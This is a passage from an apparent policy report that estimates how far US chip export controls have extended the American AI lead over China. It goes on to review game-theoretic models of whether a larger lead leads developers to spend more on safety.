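An analysis cited in Anthropic's *2028* paper compared the product plans of Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, with Nvidia's. It projects that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent as much in 2027. Epoch AI got nearly the same result for 2026 by adding up the memory that Huawei could obtain. It estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's output will be equivalent to 23 million H100s. Even at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals, Huawei would produce only 6 percent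 as much computing power as Nvidia.

Only 240,000 of those 1.5 million chips contain Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 use slower memory, and the rest use stockpiled or smuggled HBM. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. The 2024 memory controls are therefore only now starting to take full effect, two years late because of the leak.

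Huawei and Nvidia each supply only part of their country's compute. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's own AI chips in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, more than twice what Huawei will make all year. China also has other chip designers, and it imports, smuggles and rents chips.

Estimates of China's total compute vary widely. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated about 2.7 million H100-equivalents by counting shipments, smuggling, domestic production and rentals. A colleague who worked backwards from demand got 2.8 million. The close match is weak evidence that either figure is right, because the second assumes that a fifth of China's chips are working at any moment. A tenth would be about as plausible and would double the estimate. Later in the year, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington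 think tank, put the total at 4.6 million, rising to 8.8 million in 2027, as ServerNews reported. In November, ChinaTalk estimated that China was renting 1.2 million H100-equivalents and that this was about a fifth of its supply, which implies a total of roughly 6 million. Some of the increase since April is real growth.

The size of the American lead in compute depends on whose chips are counted. IFP estimates that the top American laboratories have 16 times the compute of the Chinese laboratories, including what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. A study that Anthropic cites projects an 11-fold American advantage over China's whole AI sector if Washington tightens its rules. These figures compare different groups, so they do not imply that tighter rules would shrink the lead. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compared machines by location and found 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputer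 performance in the United States and 15 percent in China, a ratio of five to one, though companies elsewhere can rent many of those machines.

Individual sites show how concentrated the American chips are. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had the equivalent of 81,000 H100s in August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, or 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Epoch measured the cooling equipment in satellite images to work out how much heat it could remove, and therefore how much power the site could use. It then combined this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Epoch also checked the result against the site's substation and backup generators.

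Horinger reached 80,000 H100-equivalents two years after the largest American site, which passed that size in August 2024 according to Epoch AI's list of record holders. But Horinger holds less than 2 percent of China's compute by IFP's count, and the best Chinese laboratories do much of their work elsewhere, on American chips.

### From a compute deficit to months

Suppose the leader's compute grows g-fold a year and the follower has one k-th as much. The leader had the follower's present amount t years ago, where gᵗ = k. Taking logarithms gives

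t = ln k / ln g.

If the compute deficit is 11-fold (k = 11) and compute grows five-fold a year (g = 5), the deficit amounts to a lag of about 18 months. But developers also find algorithms that get more out of the same chips, so g should be the growth of effective compute, which is hardware growth multiplied by algorithmic progress. If algorithms improve three-fold a year, g is 15 and the same deficit amounts to a lag of only about 11 months.

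Current estimates of hardware growth are lower than five-fold a year. Epoch AI found that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* puts growth in training compute at 4.1-fold a year since 2010. Multiplying these rates by three-fold algorithmic progress gives a g of about 10 or 12. IFP equates a 16-fold advantage with a lead of about 13 months, which implies a g of about 13. The table shows the lead in months for several compute deficits.

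| China's compute deficit | g = 3.3 (hardware only) | g = 5 | g = 13 (implied by IFP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold (location of supercomputers, 2025) | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| 9-fold (Parrack) | 22 | 16 | 10 |
| 11-fold (projection under tighter rules) | 24 | 18 | 11 |
| 16-fold (top laboratories, IFP) | 28 | 21 | 13 |
| 25-fold (Huawei's output against Nvidia's, 2026) | 33 | 24 | 15 |

Because the formula uses logarithms, errors in the compute figures have a limited effect on the estimated lead. If China has twice as much compute as IFP estimates, the lead at g = 13 shrinks by about three months. For the same reason, even a very large compute advantage produces a modest lead. At that rate of progress, the United States would need 169 times China's compute to be two years ahead.

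Anthropic expects a lead of 12 to 24 months if the United States closes the loopholes. The 11-fold advantage it cites gives a lead of just under 12 months at g = 13, and reaches 24 months only at g = 3.3, where algorithmic progress does nothing to help China. Anthropic argues that labs with more compute find more algorithms because they can run more experiments. If those labs also kept their algorithms secret, China's deficit in effective compute would be larger than its deficit in chips. The upper half of the range therefore depends on secrecy at least as much as on chips.

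The formula also assumes that both sides' compute grows at the same rate. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes a backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, from a forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present position. Published gaps are nearly always backward-looking, but the forward-looking gap matters for the AGI rationale. IFP forecasts that China's compute will roughly double in 2027. If a laboratory's compute grew at that rate and its algorithms improved three-fold a year, it would need about 19 months to make up a 16-fold deficit, whereas the backward-looking gap would be 13 months.

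Faster AI progress has the opposite effect. If AI systems took over so much research that effective compute grew 100-fold a year, a 16-fold deficit would mean a lag of only seven months. Each of those months would contain far more progress, so the leader would be further ahead in capability but by less time.

### Why the measured gap is smaller

On Epoch AI's capabilities index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. ChinaTalk's December article on a slowdown adds about two months to this gap because American companies often delay releasing their best models, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out.

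The gap looks different on other measures. On Arena, a leaderboard where people vote for the answer they prefer, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 17 percent in 2023 to 2.7 percent, according to a Stanford report cited by War on the Rocks. But people often cannot tell which of two good answers came from the stronger model. On the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many tests, the best public American model scored 65 in late November 2026 and the best Chinese one scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

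The measured gap is roughly half of the 13 months that a 16-fold compute deficit should produce. Smuggling and renting reduce the deficit, but they do not explain why the gap is shorter than expected, because IFP's count of Chinese compute already includes them.

#### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute at the time. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, and are investigating Megaspeed, a company that has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips.

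Huawei got around the rules by using a Chinese proxy company to have the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC make about 3 million dies, the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits. Heim estimates that these were enough for AI chips with the combined computing power of about a million H100s.

Rented chips are especially useful for training the most advanced models because they sit in the large clusters that this training requires. ChinaTalk estimates that they make up a fifth of all Chinese compute but a third of the compute usable for frontier training. Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs that four Chinese laboratories trained six leading models on Blackwell chips, a recent Nvidia generation that the laboratories could only have rented or smuggled.

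If China lost all its rented and smuggled chips, its compute would fall from 4.6 million H100-equivalents to about 2.9 million, using the median estimate for smuggling. Its compute deficit would grow from 16-fold to about 25-fold, which adds only two months to the lead at g = 13. The added lead is probably somewhat longer, since China's best laboratories depend on these chips more than the rest of the country does.

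The six months in ChinaTalk's title is an estimate of how much later the new rule on rentals would make Chinese companies reach a given amount of hardware, not a given level of capability. For every ten percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops, ChinaTalk's model adds a little over a month to this delay by the end of 2028. China's hardware doubles in a year, so regaining a lost third would take more than seven months. Its algorithms also keep improving during that time, so losing that third would set Chinese capabilities back by only two or three months.

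Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips, and the Chinese lag could grow to nine months, according to Tom's Hardware. These reports are early, and American labs were also making distillation harder at the time, so limited chip access may not be the only cause.

#### Distillation

IFP estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, distillation has become so valuable because American companies now spend more than half their compute on techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error, and a Chinese company can train on the resulting answers and skip most of the trials. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model, the small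 model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent. The Center for a New American Security pointed out in 2026 that distillation also frees Chinese developers' scarce compute for other uses, because the American company's chips produce the data.

IFP based its figure partly on experiments like DeepSeek's, but such evidence is scarce. The estimate also accounts for the entire difference between the predicted gap and the measured one, although there are surely other causes. ChinaTalk mentions the specialised datasets and practice environments that American laboratories buy when they are new. A company that waits a few months can buy them for far less. Stolen secrets and published research also help.

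In September 2026 Anthropic attributed a distillation campaign of 151 million exchanges with its models to Alibaba, one of China's biggest technology companies. The newsletter Interconnected had earlier argued that such companies hardly need distillation, and that it is mainly used by independent Chinese laboratories that lack data. As evidence, it noted that Anthropic had not caught any of the big companies doing it.

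Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect distillation campaigns. Anthropic says early evidence shows that distillers are collecting 90 to 99 percent less data, but it expects them to find ways around the new measures. Resellers in China still offer access to Claude through foreign proxies. Hiding the reasoning also protects programming ability less, because the model's actions remain visible and a Chinese laboratory can run the resulting code to see whether it works. If the new defences held, they could add up to six months to the lead, about three times the formula's estimate for removing every smuggled and rented chip.

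#### Efficient methods and DeepSeek

In January 2025, many people took DeepSeek as proof that the controls had failed. According to 80,000 Hours, DeepSeek had released a model that rivalled the best American ones and said it had cost $6 million to train, when American companies were spending tens of millions.

DeepSeek found ways to get more out of fewer chips, but those chips were Nvidia's. According to Epoch AI, when DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a single run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia's. DeepSeek's experience shows that the early export rules had loopholes and that a good team can do a lot with limited compute, but it is poor evidence that compute doesn't matter. The company is now adapting its software to Huawei's newer chips, so the R2 failure may already be an outdated guide to what Ascend chips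 can do.

Efficiency gains are unlikely to make up for a deficit of this size. Chinese innovations also spread to American laboratories, which have more chips to use them on. Epoch AI points out that a Chinese laboratory that learned every American technique on the day of release would still need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leader would make further progress in the meantime. Epoch also notes that MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which they would have little reason to do if copying were enough.

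#### Concentration

A country's total compute matters less for the race to AGI than the amount in its best-equipped project. Heim compares chips to factory production lines, since a company with only a few can still make one flagship product but cannot make many or sell them widely. Controls therefore do more to limit how many people and businesses can use Chinese AI than to stop China from building any single impressive model.

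Beijing could therefore narrow the gap without any new chips by pooling the country's compute in one project. In a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, China puts 10 percent of the world's compute into a single national effort, while the leading American company has 15 to 20 percent. The American company would then have at most twice as much compute as the Chinese project, a lead of about three months at g = 13. DeepSeek had barely 1 percent of the world's compute when the group wrote this. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* considers such pooling difficult because Chinese companies compete fiercely with one another. Still, it is the quickest way for Beijing to undo much of the controls' effect, and the government would be more likely to try it if it came to see AGI as urgent.

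### Whether controls speed up China's own chip-making

A common objection is that the controls are self-defeating because they give Chinese chipmakers a protected market and a strong incentive to improve. There is plenty of evidence that the market has shifted to Chinese suppliers. Nvidia had 66 percent of it in 2024, and TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers to take nearly 90 percent of the high end in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) reports that Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips this year, up from $7.5 billion.

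Customers also help a chipmaker improve. Much of Nvidia's software advantage came from AI companies that used its chips intensively and exposed faults. Epoch AI thinks Chinese laboratories could do the same for Huawei, and that the controls push them to do so. This process has barely begun, and the laboratories still choose Nvidia when they can.

Anthropic replies that Beijing was spending heavily on self-sufficiency years before the controls, under programmes such as Made in China 2025. It also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company, who said American chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect and dismissed the worry that importing them would slow self-sufficiency. Beijing's own limits on H200 imports make this reply more convincing.

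For now, the controls deprive China of far more chips than they have encouraged it to make. Even if Huawei would have made no AI chips in 2026 without the controls, an assumption very generous to the objection, they would have given China 880,000 H100-equivalents that year. Sales of three million H200s, a number the Council on Foreign Relations has considered, would have given it more than three times as much computing power, and more than China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

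The objection becomes stronger after 2030. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 if Chinese memory makers expand as fast as optimists hope. That would be at most 18 percent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. In the same year Huawei plans to start stacking layers of logic in its AI chips, which would help it get around the ban on the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Much of the equipment for stacking is outside the controls. If AGI arrives in the mid-2030s and the controls have made China's chip industry mature a few years early, the United States could lose more than it gained from them in the 2020s.

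### How much of the gap the controls cause

Chinese companies would have less compute than American ones even if they could buy any chip they liked, because they have less money. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. Brookings reports that Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while the four largest American cloud companies plan to spend $650 billion in one year.

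A rough calculation can separate the effect of China's lower spending from that of the export controls. *United States vs China* (Heffernan 2026), an investment commentary, cites a Goldman Sachs projection that big American technology companies will spend $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, and their Chinese counterparts $102 billion. If both could buy the same chips at the same prices, China's compute deficit would be about 7.5-fold, which corresponds to a delay of nine months at g = 13. The actual deficit of 16-fold corresponds to 13 months, so the controls would account for three to four months of the delay.

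That figure is probably too low, because Chinese companies would spend more if they could buy better chips. If they spent twice as much, the deficit without controls would be less than four-fold, and the controls would account for about seven of the 13 months. If distillation closes half of any lead, as IFP's figures suggest, the controls' effect on the models falls to between two and three and a half months. The result could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because the calculation mixes the spending of whole companies with the compute of laboratories, and because Beijing caused part of the shortage.

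The controls have probably slowed Chinese AI by between two and seven months so far, much less than the two years Amodei had in mind when he proposed using six months of a lead for safety. The slowdown could grow now that Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory is running out and rented chips are harder to get. It could also shrink quickly. Three million H200s would raise China's compute by about two thirds and shorten the US lead by a little over two months, about as much as ending all smuggling and renting would lengthen it.

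## Models of whether a larger lead makes developers more careful

According to premise 3, the months that the controls have added to the American lead relieve the pressure on American developers to cut corners. Nobody can observe how the same developers would have behaved with a different lead, so most research on the question uses game theory, which models competitors mathematically by assuming that each makes the choice that is best for it, given what the others choose. Such models help to work out what would have to be true for the premise to hold, but they cannot measure the effect.

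### Racing to the precipice

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely, regardless of the losers' precautions.

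A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with e = 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the follower is behind by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by dropping its own safety to just under s − D. Winning that way is worth about s − D to the follower, because that is the chance that its AI works. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. So the follower holds back if

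s − D ≤ (1 − e)s,

which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses

s = min(1, D/e).

If the gap D is 0.2 and enmity e is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. If a restriction on the follower widens the gap to 0.3, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent. This illustrates premise 3. But if the same restriction also raises enmity to 0.9, safety falls to 0.33 and the chance of disaster is 67 percent, higher than the original 60 percent.

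The break-even point in this example is an enmity of 0.75. In general, a restriction lowers the risk only if it widens the gap by a larger proportion than it raises enmity, so it is most likely to backfire where relations were already fairly good. Enmity of 0.3 could triple, while enmity of 0.9 can rise by only a ninth before it reaches 1, the highest value that Armstrong and colleagues consider.

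If the two sides' enmities differ, only the follower's matters, because the leader wins anyway. With the United States ahead, that means how much Beijing and the Chinese laboratories would hate an American victory, not how much Americans would hate a Chinese one. A chip embargo could plausibly change the Chinese side's enmity.

The model assumes that disaster is certain if the winner takes no precautions, so its percentages are not forecasts. One unit of D is the advantage that a team would get by dropping every precaution, not a fixed number of months. If dropping them would save a developer two years, a lead of six months is a gap of 0.25, and the two to seven months that the controls have added equal 0.08 to 0.29. If it would save only six months, the same lead is a gap of 1, and the leader can take every precaution without falling behind, whatever the level of enmity. The value of a given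 lead therefore depends on how much time the precautions take, which nobody knows.

#### What the teams know

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know less. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, skill matters more than risk-taking.

If no team knows its own capability or any other team's, all of them choose the same level of safety, s. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. With n teams, the cut also adds ε/n to the risk of disaster, because the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway. The gain and the added risk balance at s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

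If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Strong teams are more careful because they expect to win, and most of the danger comes from races in which every team is weak. The table gives the chance of disaster with two teams.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
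| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The risk is lowest in both rows when teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's. Compared with knowing only their own, knowing both lowers the risk in the first row and raises it in the second, where skill matters more and the teams are bitter enemies.

Premise 3 requires conditions close to those in the last column. A team that knows only its own capability cannot respond to how far behind a particular rival is, so slowing that rival does not reassure it. American developers can use benchmarks to judge the models Chinese laboratories have released, but they know much less about what those laboratories have not released.

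### Several rivals

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, though they mention in a footnote that it could vary by team. The extension below to several unequal rivals is original to this report.

Let rival i be behind the leader by Dᵢ and have enmity eᵢ. The leader has to keep all of them from gambling, so each one imposes its own limit, and the lowest limit applies:

s = min(1, D₁/e₁, D₂/e₂, …).

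Suppose an American laboratory leads two rivals. A Chinese laboratory is behind by 0.2 with enmity 0.5, which limits the leader's safety to 0.4. A second American laboratory is behind by only 0.15, but its enmity is 0.3, so its limit is 0.5. The lower limit applies, so the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If a restriction widens the Chinese gap to 0.3, the Chinese limit rises to 0.6, but the American rival's limit of 0.5 now applies, and the chance of disaster falls to 50 percent instead of 40. Widening the Chinese gap beyond 0.25 does not reduce the chance of disaster any further.

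The domestic rival limits the benefit of a restriction but not the harm. If the restriction also raises Chinese enmity to 0.9, the Chinese limit drops to 0.33 and again determines the leader's safety. The chance of disaster is then 67 percent, the same as without the second American laboratory.

Whether a Chinese or an American rival sets the limit depends on how far each is behind the leader and on its enmity with the leader. If the nearest American rival were two months behind and the nearest Chinese rival seven, the Chinese rival would set the limit only if its enmity with the leader were more than three and a half times the American rival's. That is possible, because an American company would probably rather lose to another American company than cause a disaster.

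The risk also depends on the number of teams. When everyone knows all capabilities and μ equals e, the original model gives a 67 percent chance of disaster with two teams and 83 percent with five, because the top two of five teams are usually closer in capability than two teams competing alone.

### When the better team can lose

In the original model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

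1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂))).

The parameter m is the decisiveness of the race. A state whose score is 0.2 higher wins 73 percent of the time when m is 5 and 88 percent of the time when m is 10. As m grows without limit, the result for known capabilities approaches min(1, D/e), the same as in the original model.

Solving their equations for the three cases worked out above gives the following chances of disaster.

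| | D = 0.2, e = 0.5 | D = 0.3, e = 0.5 | D = 0.3, e = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher score always wins | 60% | 40% | 67% |
| m = 10 | 51% | 41% | 68% |
| m = 5 | 15% | 9% | 50% |

Luck makes every developer more careful, because cutting corners no longer guarantees a win. It also reduces the benefit of a wider gap from 20 percentage points to six. But at m = 5, a restriction that widens the gap and also raises enmity to 0.9 still more than triples the risk. So the less certain it is that the best-equipped project will reach AGI first, the more the case for slowing China depends on not provoking it.

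Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a race becomes more decisive as the technology becomes better understood. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the United States could accurately forecast how long a bomb would take, and it later went ahead with the first test despite a physicist's fear that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. If AGI follows this pattern, the race will be most dangerous, and a lead most valuable, near the end of development.

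#### When knowing the gap adds danger

A state that learns how far apart the two sides are may feel less pressure if the gap is wide, or drop its precautions if the gap is narrow. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect dominates only in very decisive races with high enmity. With enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public knowledge becomes more dangerous than private knowledge once m passes about 6.

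Information about a rival's progress can make competitors speed up or slow down. In the space race, the Soviet Union's launch of the first satellite in October 1957 showed everyone how close the race was, and the United States hurried to launch its own within four months. In the missile race, the Americans sped up because they mistakenly believed there was a "missile gap", and better information would probably have calmed them.

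These cases make the argument easier to follow but are weak evidence for it. Emery-Xu and colleagues picked them to fit the model, and the missile case is mostly about how many weapons a country built, not how carefully it built them. Still, they suggest a problem for people who publicise China's progress to win support for export controls, because telling developers that the gap is narrow gives them a reason to hurry, whether or not that is true.

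### When a distant follower gambles

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader always wins, and it cuts its own safety just enough to stay ahead of the follower. If the follower might deploy a dangerous system itself, a larger lead can increase the risk of catastrophe.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states whose knowledge of a technology grows by chance from level 1 to level 3. At level 3 the technology is safe. Before that, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, at level 2, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The more powerful version is more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both sides. A state's payoff falls by e if it loses and by 1 if there is a disaster.

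A follower at level 1 can deploy only one version, which it barely understands. If it catches up to level 2, it can get the same performance from a less risky version. So a desperate follower may be reckless while it is behind and more careful once it has caught up.

Stafford and colleagues find that whether the follower gambles on its inferior technology depends on how hostile it is to the leader and how likely the technology is to work. For some ranges of the other risks, the outcome depends on the product of these two factors. When the product is high, the follower gambles, and the race is more dangerous with a gap than with a tie. When it is moderate, the follower waits until it has caught up, so a tie is more dangerous than a gap. When it is very low, both sides wait for the safe version. A hostile follower may also be so far behind that gambling is hopeless, and then the overall risk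 is often at its lowest.

For premise 3, this means that slowing a close and hostile rival could raise the risk at first, and lower it only once the rival is too far behind to try to catch up. China, about half a year behind, looks more like a capable follower than a hopeless one, and a few more months would not change that. A restriction so tight that no Chinese laboratory could train a system close to AGI might. Lacking chips differs from lacking knowledge in this respect, because a laboratory without enough compute may be unable to catch up even by taking risks.

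*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (May 2026) models two countries that can each either pause or race at a safety level of 0.85. Suppose technological uncertainty (σ) is 0.15 and one country pauses. If the two are level, racing raises the other's chance of winning from 50 to 73 percent. If the gap is 0.45, racing raises the leader's chance only from 95 to 98 percent, but it raises the follower's from 5 to 12 percent. A larger lead therefore weakens both sides' temptation to race, but the leader's more than the follower's. How much this helps depends on whether a follower's recklessness could cause a disaster.

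Emery-Xu and colleagues consider an extension in which the loser's precautions count as well as the winner's, as they would if both sides ran dangerous tests during the race. In this version, the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's share of the responsibility for safety grows, because each side gets less of the benefit of its own care and the likely loser tends to be less careful.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford and his co-authors, also finds that making a technology safer can increase the danger, because states then deploy versions they would otherwise have held back. In an example with enmity at 0.3, both sides deploy their most powerful versions whenever the chance of disaster per attempt is below about 17 percent. Above about 20 percent, a safer outcome is possible in which neither side deploys anything while one is ahead. Research that cut the danger of an attempt from 21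 to 16 percent would therefore raise the overall risk. To reduce the risk, a leader who spends extra months on safety needs to make substantial progress or keep the results from encouraging others to deploy.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a bargain in which the follower gives up a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the prize is large, the bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between the two countries is neither too small nor too large. A restriction could move them into or out of that range.

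### When a leader can pause and start again

The models above mostly treat caution as a one-time choice or a decision about when to deploy. In several models from 2026, competitors can slow down and speed up while they watch each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can develop AI at any speed between 0 and 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g below 1. Once the best AI is ahead of safety research, there is a constant threat of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Fudenberg and Koh wrote the model for companies but think it might also apply to the United States and China.

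In this model, a leader can slow to speed g and develop safely until the follower catches up. If the lead is G, measured in time at full speed, catching up takes G/(1 − g). With g at one half, each six months of lead would give the leader a year of safe development. The model gives both firms the same top speed, but a chip restriction could lower the follower's. If the follower's top speed fell below g, it would never catch up, so a lasting cut in a rival's speed is worth more than a one-off delay that sets the rival back by the same amount today.

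Whether the leader slows down at all depends on what it expects to happen once the follower catches up. In one example, the leader starts exactly at the limit of safety with a lead of 0.1. If the follower will also slow down after catching up, the leader does best to go slowly and let it catch up. With the same lead and the same danger, the leader races if the follower will keep racing, because racing at once is worth 0.3448 to it, compared with 0.3396 for slowing down until the follower catches up.

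Fudenberg and Koh find that both firms race when the danger is low. When it is high, constant racing is no longer stable. When it is moderate, racing and mutual restraint are both stable, and a lead is useful only if there is also some reason to trust the other side.

They also find that secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm can hide its best models for a period L before releasing them, it can cheat for that long and build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival notices. Knowing a rival's capabilities can be dangerous in the one-off models, but it is useful in a continuing race because each side can then see the other's restraint and respond with its own.

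*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a related model in which firms can stop but not restart, and the risk comes from developing AI, not from having it. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the most advanced AI ends up between the level where a monopolist would stop and a higher limit that competition sets. In several of the paper's examples these two levels are close together, so removing the rival altogether would do little to reduce how far the leader goes, which counts against premise 3. But if firms are slow to notice that a rival has stopped, or doubt that it ever would, both may continue until there is a disaster. In that case, better monitoring could reduce the risk more than a larger lead would.

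The number of competitors also matters in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When the number of firms is below a critical level, it also makes the race safer, because firms have enough for both speed and safety. Above that level, extra resources make a disaster more likely, and firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do more harm than good.

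Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that the best policy might be to limit the number of competitors and support those that remain. An embargo would fit that advice if it forced Chinese laboratories out of the race, but might not if it left them competing with fewer chips, because they could cut back on safety first. But the result concerns resources for all firms, so it applies only loosely to a restriction on one country.

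### How people behave in a laboratory race

Real people may not act as game theory predicts. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants and had them choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate reward, but it added to their own chance of a setback after winning or tying. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after every further round.

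Both of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent made no significant difference, and neither did a player's general attitude to risk. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 people. When both players had just chosen safe, each step ahead reduced a player's odds of choosing unsafe by about a quarter, which is consistent with premise 3.

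This support is weak because the result was barely statistically significant, and it lost significance when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. The effect also disappeared among players who had just chosen unsafe. If anything, they were slightly more likely to choose unsafe again when they were ahead. This is a problem for premise 3, because a developer that got ahead by rushing may not become more careful once it leads. The opponent's last move predicted a player's choice better than being ahead did. A player's odds of choosing unsafe were about 80 percent higher after the opponent had done so. The setbacks in the game also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster would hurt everyone.

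### What the models leave out

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes competitive underinvestment in safety as a familiar mechanism, and in the models generally, fear of losing can make developers less careful. The models are much less informative about how a restriction on one side would change this effect. Most take the gap and the enmity between developers as given, so anyone judging an export control needs other sources to estimate how it would change both.

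Some models cannot test premise 3. One is *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which two identical countries choose between normal and accelerated development, so neither starts with a lead. The report finds that countries accelerate when the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risks, and that cooperation becomes more stable when it does not. It also assumes that governments guide their companies' choices, which leaves out competition within a country.

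In most of these models, the follower's progress does not depend on the leader's. If China is a fast follower, its progress does depend on the leader's, so the leader can take more safety precautions than D/e suggests. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) includes a related effect, in which a firm delays its own release to learn from a rival's experience, so competition sometimes leads to too much waiting instead of too much haste. Most of the models also leave out preventive war.

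*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that the leader gains nothing from finishing sooner than it needs to, so the leader uses its whole lead for safety. This assumption favours the AGI rationale more than any other in the model, and it builds in premise 4. If the leader used only half of its lead for safety, widening that lead from 0.2 to 0.3 at an enmity of 0.5 would cut the chance of disaster from 80 to 70 percent, half the reduction in the original model.

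## Whether American developers would spend a lead on safety

Unlike the leader in *Racing to the Precipice*, real AI companies gain customers and investors by finishing early. Premise 4, that the leader uses its lead for safety, therefore needs separate evidence.

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts strategies for keeping control of AI by how much political will they require and how much time they leave for safety work. Plan A requires the most political will, and in Plan E almost nobody makes an effort.

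| Plan | Who acts | Time for safety | Does a longer lead over China help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through an international agreement | About 10 years | Not directly |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | Yes |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | Only if its nearest rival is Chinese |
| D | A small team inside a company, with limited compute | Very little | Hardly |
| E | Almost nobody | None | No |

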